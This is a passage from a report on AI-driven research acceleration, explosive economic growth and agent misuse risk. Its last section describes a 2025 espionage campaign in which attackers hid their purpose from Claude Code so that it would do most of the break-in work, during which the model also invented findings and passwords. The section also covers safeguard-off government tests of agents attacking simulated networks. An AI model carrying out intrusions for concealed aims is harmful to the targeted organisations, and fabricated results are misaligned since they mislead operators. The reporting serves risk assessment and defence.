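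Ho and Whitfill also estimated $r$ using data from OpenAI. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Combined, with two thirds of the weight on computing power, these inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language-model algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, which gives an $r$ of roughly 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. So an $r$ above 1 is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to support a forecast.

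### The feedback loops today

AI doesn't do all the research yet, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test. It adds up feedback loops, each as strong as the product of the elasticities along it. In the simplest version, progress accelerates if

$$(1-\beta) + \varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 > 1$$

The first term is the loop in which existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second loop, better algorithms make AI more capable ($\varepsilon_1$), and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster ($\varepsilon_2$). If $\beta$ is 0.9, $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_2$ is 1.2, the total is $(1 - 0.9) + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.7$, and progress fades unless companies keep adding staff or chips. If better agents raise $\varepsilon_2$ to 2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself. Under full automation, the second loop has strength $\lambda$, so acceleration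 again requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\beta$.

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and rearrange the condition:

$$r \times 6.5 \times p > 1$$

Here $p$ is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. Models gain 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of about 2.7 (4.5 points per doubling), and the calculation assumes that better algorithms raise scores just as much. The team sets $r$ to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. One more point must then make research about 15% more productive.

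So far, each point seems to add less than 15% to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was hard to distinguish from zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive.

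Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and it applies only to labour. If labour accounts for half of research effort, research only doubles, and the figure drops to about 4% per point. But this is an average since early 2025, so it would understate any recent rise, and there are signs of one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

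### Why r can exceed 1 before progress accelerates

The estimates of $r$ describe what would happen if AI did all the research. The 15% test measures whether AI already contributes enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Both findings can be true, since a developer could have an $r$ of 1.4 while its agents still leave too much of the work to people.

They are not independent, however, because $r$ appears in the test:

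| r | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.4 | 11% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

With Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold falls to 8%, which the generous figure of 9% would already exceed. "Not yet" still seems the better answer because so much is wrong with the 9% figure, but it is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

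The same formula implies that automating all of AI research would not guarantee an acceleration, contrary to what Good assumed in the 1960s. In the simple model of full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce and adds about 4.5 points to the index, or 15% more research per point. If $r$ is exactly 1, full automation therefore only just reaches the threshold, and progress continues at a constant rate.

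### Computing power for experiments

The strongest objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is probably that researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. The strength of this objection depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually sets a limit.

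The limit could still be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which $\sigma$ is about 0.83. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeds up progress by at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)} = 2^5 = 32$$

times. A speed-up that stops at thirtyfold would not be self-sustaining for ever, but it would fit a great deal of progress into a short time.

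*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

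But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest training run. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. This gave a $\sigma$ of about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms do not help here, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same proportion.

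The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption means that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so a result that depends on that number is especially unreliable.

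A middle case, with $\sigma = 1$, also makes an explosion less likely. Adding labour always helps, but $r$ must be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which lowers their estimates of $r$ from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

The best reply is that researchers can often predict the result of a large run from much smaller ones. If AI researchers got better at this, each chip would support more useful tests. A company with a fixed stock of chips might also look for different algorithms that suit small runs. Developers have favoured methods that work well at large scale partly because they expected more chips every year. Both replies are reasonable but mostly untested. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, which would be more informative than another regression on four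 companies.

### Training data

Models also need something to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress, and people may have little to teach systems that are better than they are. Some researchers think most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Filtering web text, for example, gives a large gain that a company can't repeat.

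In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data through reinforcement learning, because answers are quick to check. AI research is partly like this, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an answer may take months in a laboratory. A shortage of data may therefore confine an acceleration to fields where answers are quick to check, rather than stop it altogether. Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely in the near term that AI will advance quickly in narrow skills that are easy to check than in the broad ones that most of the economy needs.

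### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A METR experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that agents have a similar limit. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from spending on human labour.

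Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Research accelerates only if both improve, because efficiency gains alone leave it limited by the tasks people still do, and capability gains alone spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

The tasks left to humans would limit the speed of research less if progress on other tasks could make up for slow progress on them. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about this, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would speed up research at most sixfold, and on 90% of them at most about 370-fold. If no task can make up for another, the limits are twofold and tenfold, as in Amdahl's law.

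Each kind of progress has its own version of $r$, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of its tasks, and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. Efficiency had the lower value in 80% of the simulations, which is a sturdier result.

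The capability estimate may be too optimistic. It assumes that an agent can do every task shorter than its horizon, but today's agents fail at some short tasks and are weak at choosing what to study. If judgment is the last part of research left to automate, longer horizons will not automate it at the same rate as other tasks. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It could also be too pessimistic, because it counts AI research judgment far better than any person's only as extra efficiency.

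AI could also speed up only part of the work, which would limit the total gain. If agents can improve only the parts of training that make up half its cost, for example, training becomes at most twice as efficient and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. While it lasted, it would be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion.

### Training runs that take months

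A large training run can take three months or more, and the previous model does the research until the run finishes. If the workforce improves only once every three months, research takes about 27 months to reach a tenfold pace, compared with 17 months in the earlier calculation with the same inputs.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms also shorten training runs, as they have in the past, so the delay from training could keep shrinking. A company can also improve a finished model with further training or better scaffolding, which is much quicker than training a new one. These methods would help, but it is unclear how much they can improve a model.

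Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, centres his analysis on this delay and calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. In the equations, an $r$ above 1 produces infinite progress at a definite date. Ord proves that this cannot happen if the generation time is fixed, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of improvements fit into a finite time.

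An old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running twice as fast on those computers, they achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If this pattern continued, the doublings would become infinitely frequent after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take three years and nine months, and after that computers get 16 times faster every year, which is an extremely fast but constant rate of growth.

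Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI replaced slow human steps, settle at a high but steady growth rate once the generation time stopped falling, then level off at some limit of the hardware, the data or the type of algorithm. Where it levelled off would matter at least as much as whether growth had ever been explosive. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

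Ord also shows that short-term measurements cannot prove that an explosion has begun, or rule one out, unless one assumes the same equation will keep holding. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, yet a process could follow that pattern forever without reaching infinity. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, similarly notes that in experiments where a system improves itself over a few generations, a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. A score above the 15% threshold would therefore be evidence of acceleration at that moment. How long the acceleration could last would depend on how far companies can shorten the loop.

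## What growth theory predicts when agents can do most work

Agents could change how the whole economy grows even if AI research never becomes self-sustaining. Once agents and robots can do a person's job, firms can buy more labour the way they now buy more machines, instead of being limited by the number of people available. Part of each year's output then goes into more AI workers and robots, which raise the next year's output. Economists mostly accept this mechanism, but their forecasts of the extra growth range from less than 0.1 to nearly 30 percentage points a year.

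### Labour that money can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from a standard production function:

$$Y = A L^{0.7} K^{0.3}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital (such as machines and buildings) and $A$ is the level of technology. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.7%. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by only $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.23, because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output.

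Suppose ten people live on an island with $3 million of machines and produce goods worth $1 million a year. They save a fifth of that, $200,000, and their technology never improves. If they can spend these savings only on machines, their capital grows by 6.7% in the first year and their output by 2%. Each new machine adds less output than the last, so after 30 years output grows by less than 1% a year.

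Now suppose the islanders can also buy AI workers, each of which does one person's work and costs $15,000, roughly Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for computing power equal to a human brain. The first year's savings buy 13 AI workers, which more than doubles the workforce and raises output by 81%. Machines then become scarce, so the islanders must buy those too. Growth slows to 29% a year and stays there because labour and machines now grow together.

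| What the savings can buy | Growth in the first year | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 2% | Falls towards zero |
| Machines, and AI workers at $150,000 each | 9% | 6% |
| Machines, and AI workers at $15,000 each | 81% | 29% |

The $150,000 figure comes from a higher estimate of how much computing the brain does. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, or whether an AI worker needs as much computing as a brain. Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, a cost ten times higher would fall to today's lower figure in a little over eight years.

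Some of the example's other assumptions are generous. If every AI worker also needed a $30,000 robot, long-run growth would be about 14% instead of 29%. Chips and machines also wear out. If both lost 30% of their value each year, the islanders' savings would only just replace the losses, and they would have to save 40% of their output to grow by 29%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

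Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic literature on full automation and conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself. They also expect labour's share of income to fall sharply, although wages could still rise if total income grew fast enough.

### The case for explosive growth

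Explosive growth usually means growth of about 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for it, one of which is the rapid increase in AI workers on the island.

Another argument adds new ideas. A factory can use a battery only once at a time, but every factory can use a better battery design at once. Suppose that doubling all the inputs money can buy multiplies output by $2^d$ directly. The extra research it pays for eventually multiplies output by a further $2^r$, where $r$ is the returns to research effort. If

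$$d + r > 1$$

then doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. For the American economy as a whole, $r$ is only about 0.32, much lower than most estimates for AI research, so $d$ has to be above 0.68. If AI could replace all labour, people could double output by copying every factory along with its AI staff, which would make $d$ equal to 1.

This model fits the broad pattern of history. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. It stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. Other explanations, such as better institutions, also fit much of this history, and nobody has tested the model on an economy with artificial workers.

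The remaining argument requires only a large one-time gain in output. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and the people and machines that did them move to the other 10%. Under a mid-range assumption about how easily tasks can substitute for one another, output rises 100-fold. Growth would average 31% a year if the change took 17 years, but only 12% if it took 40. Erdil and Besiroglu find this argument less robust than the other two. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million AI workers, so a gain of this size would require far more chips.

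### What could prevent it

Land and energy would eventually limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think the limits are distant. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much power from sunlight as people use, and towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Output could therefore grow perhaps 100-fold even if the economy never used resources more efficiently. Building power stations and factories quickly enough looks harder than finding the land and energy for them. China managed about 10% growth a year for long periods, with single years near 15%. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did in its best years, and China had the advantage of being able to copy technology that richer countries had already developed.

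Automation could also be slow, particularly if robots take much longer than computer agents to become useful. Even a 10,000-fold increase in output, spread over 80 years, would mean average growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that full automation would take so long and argue that growth would surge near the end, as AI took over the last tasks holding back everything else. Their answer is reasonable if AI can eventually do every task, but there would be no surge if some tasks always needed people.

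Governments might restrict AI, as they have restricted nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the result to be closer to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They argue that a country that held back would give up too much wealth and military strength. They cite England, which tried to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example is better evidence about keeping a technology from foreigners than about regulating its use at home. A law requiring a doctor to approve every prescription, for instance, is fairly easy to enforce and would reserve that task for humans.

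Unreliable AI would have a similar effect, since people would have to supervise it. If people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, and tasks were poor substitutes for one another, automating everything else would raise output about eightfold. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of 11% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu think each of these obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Together, the obstacles lower that chance less than they would if they were independent, because most of them matter only if a few human tasks can hold back the whole economy.

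### The weak-link reply

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that a few human tasks can do exactly that. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, here between different tasks rather than between researchers and computing power. The case $\sigma = 0.5$ is easy to work out. Let tasks that account for a share $a$ of all costs produce an amount $X$, and let the other tasks produce $Z$. Then

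$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{a}{X} + \frac{1-a}{Z}$$

where $X$, $Z$ and total output $Y$ all start at 1. If AI makes the first group of tasks free and unlimited, $X$ becomes infinite and $a/X$ disappears. Nothing has changed in the other group, so

$$Y = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

Perfecting half of all tasks therefore only doubles output. This is Amdahl's law again, with the economy in place of a research project. For other values of $\sigma$ below 1, output rises by the factor

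$$\left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of costs perfected | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, and freed workers and machines move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

Jones and Tonetti use half of all labour as a rough stand-in for cognitive work. With their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only about 19% larger.

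The last column is why Erdil and Besiroglu get a 100-fold gain from automating 90% of tasks, while this formula gives a tenfold gain. They assume that an accountant whose work AI takes over finds a job in, say, nursing or construction, which raises output there too. That seems more realistic over a few decades, though some people would never switch. Jones and Tonetti use the simple formula as an introduction to their full model, in which labour moves between tasks.

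Most of the disagreement is therefore about $\sigma$. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti point out that such estimates are upper limits on $\sigma$, because firms can also switch a task from people to machines, which makes labour and capital easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. They also note that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% recently, although chips became far more powerful. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it.

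Jones and Tonetti make the better case about the economy as it is now. But $\sigma$ describes how work is done today, and AI might help people find ways to avoid a weak link altogether. Online banking, for instance, meant most customers no longer needed a bank teller, even though it didn't make tellers faster.

### How slowly growth could explode

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation produces new ideas, which make more automation possible. They ran the model with two sets of numbers, one based on the American private economy since 1950 and the other on the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster.

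With the historical numbers, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. People would be 13% richer in 2060 than if growth had stayed at 2%. If the whole economy instead behaved like the computer industry, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. (No real economy can do that, but it shows that nothing in the model stops the acceleration.)

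The model starts slowly because growth has come mainly from giving machines new kinds of work, which has taken decades. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with much better machines for the tasks already automated. Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined.

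The historical numbers are shaky because no official statistics record which tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti instead asked ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate how far businesses had automated them in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". By these estimates, machines in the private economy have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

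### Why 13% might be enough

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a very different result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate.

They use "explosive" to mean growth that keeps rising until output becomes infinite, which is a stricter definition than growth of 30% a year. The 13% threshold is where the feedback loops become strong enough to keep growth accelerating. An economy just past it would meet their definition but might take many decades to grow noticeably faster.

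The threshold is so low partly because the model has more feedback loops than the island. AI workers produce goods, improve AI software and design better chips, and the extra income pays for more of all three. Past research has also produced much larger gains for the same effort in chips than in the rest of the economy. If the model used only Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the whole economy, the machines' share of production would have to rise from about 35% to 68%, which would mean automating at least half of what people do.

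The other reason is an assumption about $\sigma$. Davidson and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that they set it to 1, which rules out weak links. Output is then

$$Y = X^{a} Z^{1-a}$$

and it grows without limit if $X$ does, however small $a$ is. Suppose agents do a million times as much of the tasks that make up 13% of costs, while everything else stays the same. With $\sigma = 1$, output rises sixfold. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it rises by 15%, and further agents add almost nothing. The 13% threshold therefore can't be used as a forecast for an economy with weak links. The same caution applies to another of the team's calculations, in which fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite output within six years.

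Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links matter, but they argue that explosive growth remains possible if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, because each task it takes over removes a weak link. Jones and Tonetti's model works in much the same way, so the two teams disagree more about how fast this process will go than about how it works.

As a rough calculation, suppose automated tasks are free and unlimited, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With $\sigma = 0.5$, output grows by 30% a year if AI takes over about 12% of the remaining human work every year. With $\sigma = 0.3$, AI would have to take over about 17% every year. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the automation rate starts at 1.7% a year for the private economy and 4% for the computer industry. Explosive growth would therefore need automation several times faster than it has been even in the computer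 industry.

Agents have improved faster than that on tests. In thirteen months, the share of Remote Labor Index projects that the best agent could not complete to a professional standard fell by about 40%. But growth depends on how much work businesses actually give to agents, which the index doesn't measure, and much of the economy's work is physical. The share of paid work that businesses move from people to agents each year would be a better guide to growth than any benchmark score, but no official statistic measures it yet.

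### What separates the forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, the lowest of the well-known forecasts. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data behind that calculation and estimated 0.7 points. At the other extreme, Bayesian Investor expects automation much sooner than Jones does, and so predicts in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

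| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 over a decade | AI saves a little on a limited set of tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 over a decade | AI affects more tasks, or saves more on each |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical numbers | 0.5 by 2075 | Automation continues much as before |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Nearly 8 by 2040 | Every industry automates like the computer industry |
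| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 28, with even odds this century | AI can replace people in most or all tasks |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 28 by 2040 | AI does so within about 15 years |

These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different periods and some are for productivity while others are for total output. Acemoglu could be right about the next decade, and Erdil and Besiroglu about the century. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, takes a similar position, forecasting rapid progress in AI but modest growth for a decade or two.

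Forecasters would not necessarily agree more if AI progressed faster. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed experts and found that their predictions differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Someone who believes that weak links limit growth could see agents master mathematics and programming and still not raise their growth forecast by much.

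### The latest American figures

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast, but growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second, and 0.2% at the end of that year. The government first estimated growth in the latest quarter at 3.4%, and the 0.9-point revision is larger than the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's.

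Much of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while home building shrank. A new data centre counts towards output when it is built, even if the agents it runs never do anything useful. Building it corresponds to the step in the island example where people spend their savings on AI workers. Faster growth depends on the next step, in which those workers produce more than they cost.

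Output per hour is a better test of that step. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but by only 2.4% over the full year. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That faster growth began before capable agents existed, and it is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, where robots should eventually matter most, output per hour fell slightly over the past year.

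So far, the figures look much more like Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario than their computer-industry one, in which income per person was already growing by 4.2% a year when the simulation began in 2020. They are a much weaker guide to the 2030s, because even an explosion in growth could begin slowly. The figures also don't show that AI has contributed little, because it could be keeping growth from slowing down, as Jones suggests electricity, engines and computers may each have done.

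The fall in labour's share of income gives a little more support to forecasters who expect rapid automation. Labour's share fell to 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Over the past year, output per hour rose 2.4% while hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation. Trammell and Korinek predict such a fall, but it started well before agents could do much work. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income in the private economy rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Other changes, such as larger profits for a few dominant firms, could also have lowered labour's share.

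Some benefits will never appear in these figures. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014, so leaving out free services probably doesn't hide explosive growth. Better health could be a much larger omission. If AI-led research gave people several more decades of healthy life, as Conversable Economist imagines, that could matter more to them than the effect on national output.

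Several years of growth in output per hour well above 3%, in hospitals, shops and building firms as well as in technology companies, would be a clearer test than one more fast quarter of data-centre construction, from which economists would learn very little.

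## How misuse risk arises, and the case of computer attacks

The harm from misuse depends on how many people want to cause it as well as on what agents can do. The harm to expect in a year is roughly

$$H = N \times a \times p \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of people willing to attack, $a$ is the number of attempts each of them makes, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage from a success. An agent can raise all four. Imagine a country where 1,000 people break into small firms' computers and demand money:

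| | Without agents | With agents | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People willing to attack | 1,000 | 1,500 | Some who thought it too difficult now try |
| Attempts per person a year | 4 | 20 | Agents work on several firms at once |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | Agents make fewer mistakes than beginners |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | Agents find the most valuable files |
| Expected harm a year | $4 million | $54 million | |

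No factor rises more than fivefold, but expected harm rises 13.5-fold. In practice, the increases would partly offset one another, because newcomers are probably less skilled than existing attackers and firms become more careful after a wave of attacks.

Expected harm also doesn't show how the damage is spread. Hundreds of small thefts and a slim chance of a long power cut could have the same expected harm, but they need different precautions. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, contrasts help that adds up across many novices with help that lets a single attacker do large-scale damage. The Forum leaves open which kind of harm should count for more.

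### Advice, work and uplift

A chatbot that gives advice leaves the attacker to do the work. If a break-in takes 100 hours, 20 of them spent looking things up, a chatbot with instant answers cuts it to 80 hours, and the attacker can make 1.25 times as many attempts. An agent that does 90 of the 100 hours leaves the attacker only 10, which allows ten times as many attempts. An agent also helps beginners who could not have used the advice because they often can't tell why a step failed. The agent reads the error message and tries something else.

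Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. In the example, the people who succeeded 2% of the time already had search engines, manuals and free security software, so the agent's uplift is the difference between 2% and 3%. A model that explains something dangerous gives little uplift if a textbook explains it just as well. Amazon's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

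Other AI models make the comparison harder. If a free open-weight model had already raised the chance of success to 2.8%, the developer of a new model that raised it to 3% could fairly say that its model added very little, even though AI as a whole had raised the chance by half. Open-weight models also keep improving. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. So a developer that withholds a model probably delays its uplift by months rather than years, although AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the larger jumps of spring 2026 as quickly.

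### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Computer attacks need no laboratory, materials or transport, so an agent can do nearly all the work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and confirms that a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

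People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as which data to steal. Agents did an estimated 80–90% of the rest, from mapping the networks to sorting the stolen information. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The group had built software to coordinate the agents but relied mostly on free security tools. It concealed its purpose from the model.

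If people supply only 10–20% of the effort, the same staff can attempt five to ten times as many break-ins, provided the agents' work is as good as people's. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The campaign is good evidence that agents can replace hackers' labour. It is weaker evidence that agents give hackers skills they lack, because a state-backed group could have hired people to do the same work, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations it would have breached without Claude. Safety frameworks are less prepared for highly skilled groups like this one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks concentrate on novices and generally set no thresholds for such groups, which may be able to do the most damage.

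### Tests of complete attacks

AISI tests whether agents can carry out a whole attack on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. One range, *The Last Ones*, imitates a small, weakly defended company, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers.

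| Result published | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Later version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Later version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

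The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the December ones from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $50,000, less than a year's pay for many security specialists. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons a real attack would be harder. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A customer of the public version would face the safeguards, and a well-run company might notice an intruder within five hours.

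A moderate improvement in the reliability of each step can turn a nearly hopeless attack into a likely one, which makes the jump from no successes to only successes less surprising. If all 32 steps of an attack have to work and each works 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because an agent can retry a failed step.

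The improvement between the same two generations of model was smaller on separate challenges, in which the security company Irregular asked them to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These agents therefore still cannot find flaws in some well-built systems, at least within the limits of the test.

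AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. It is unclear by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

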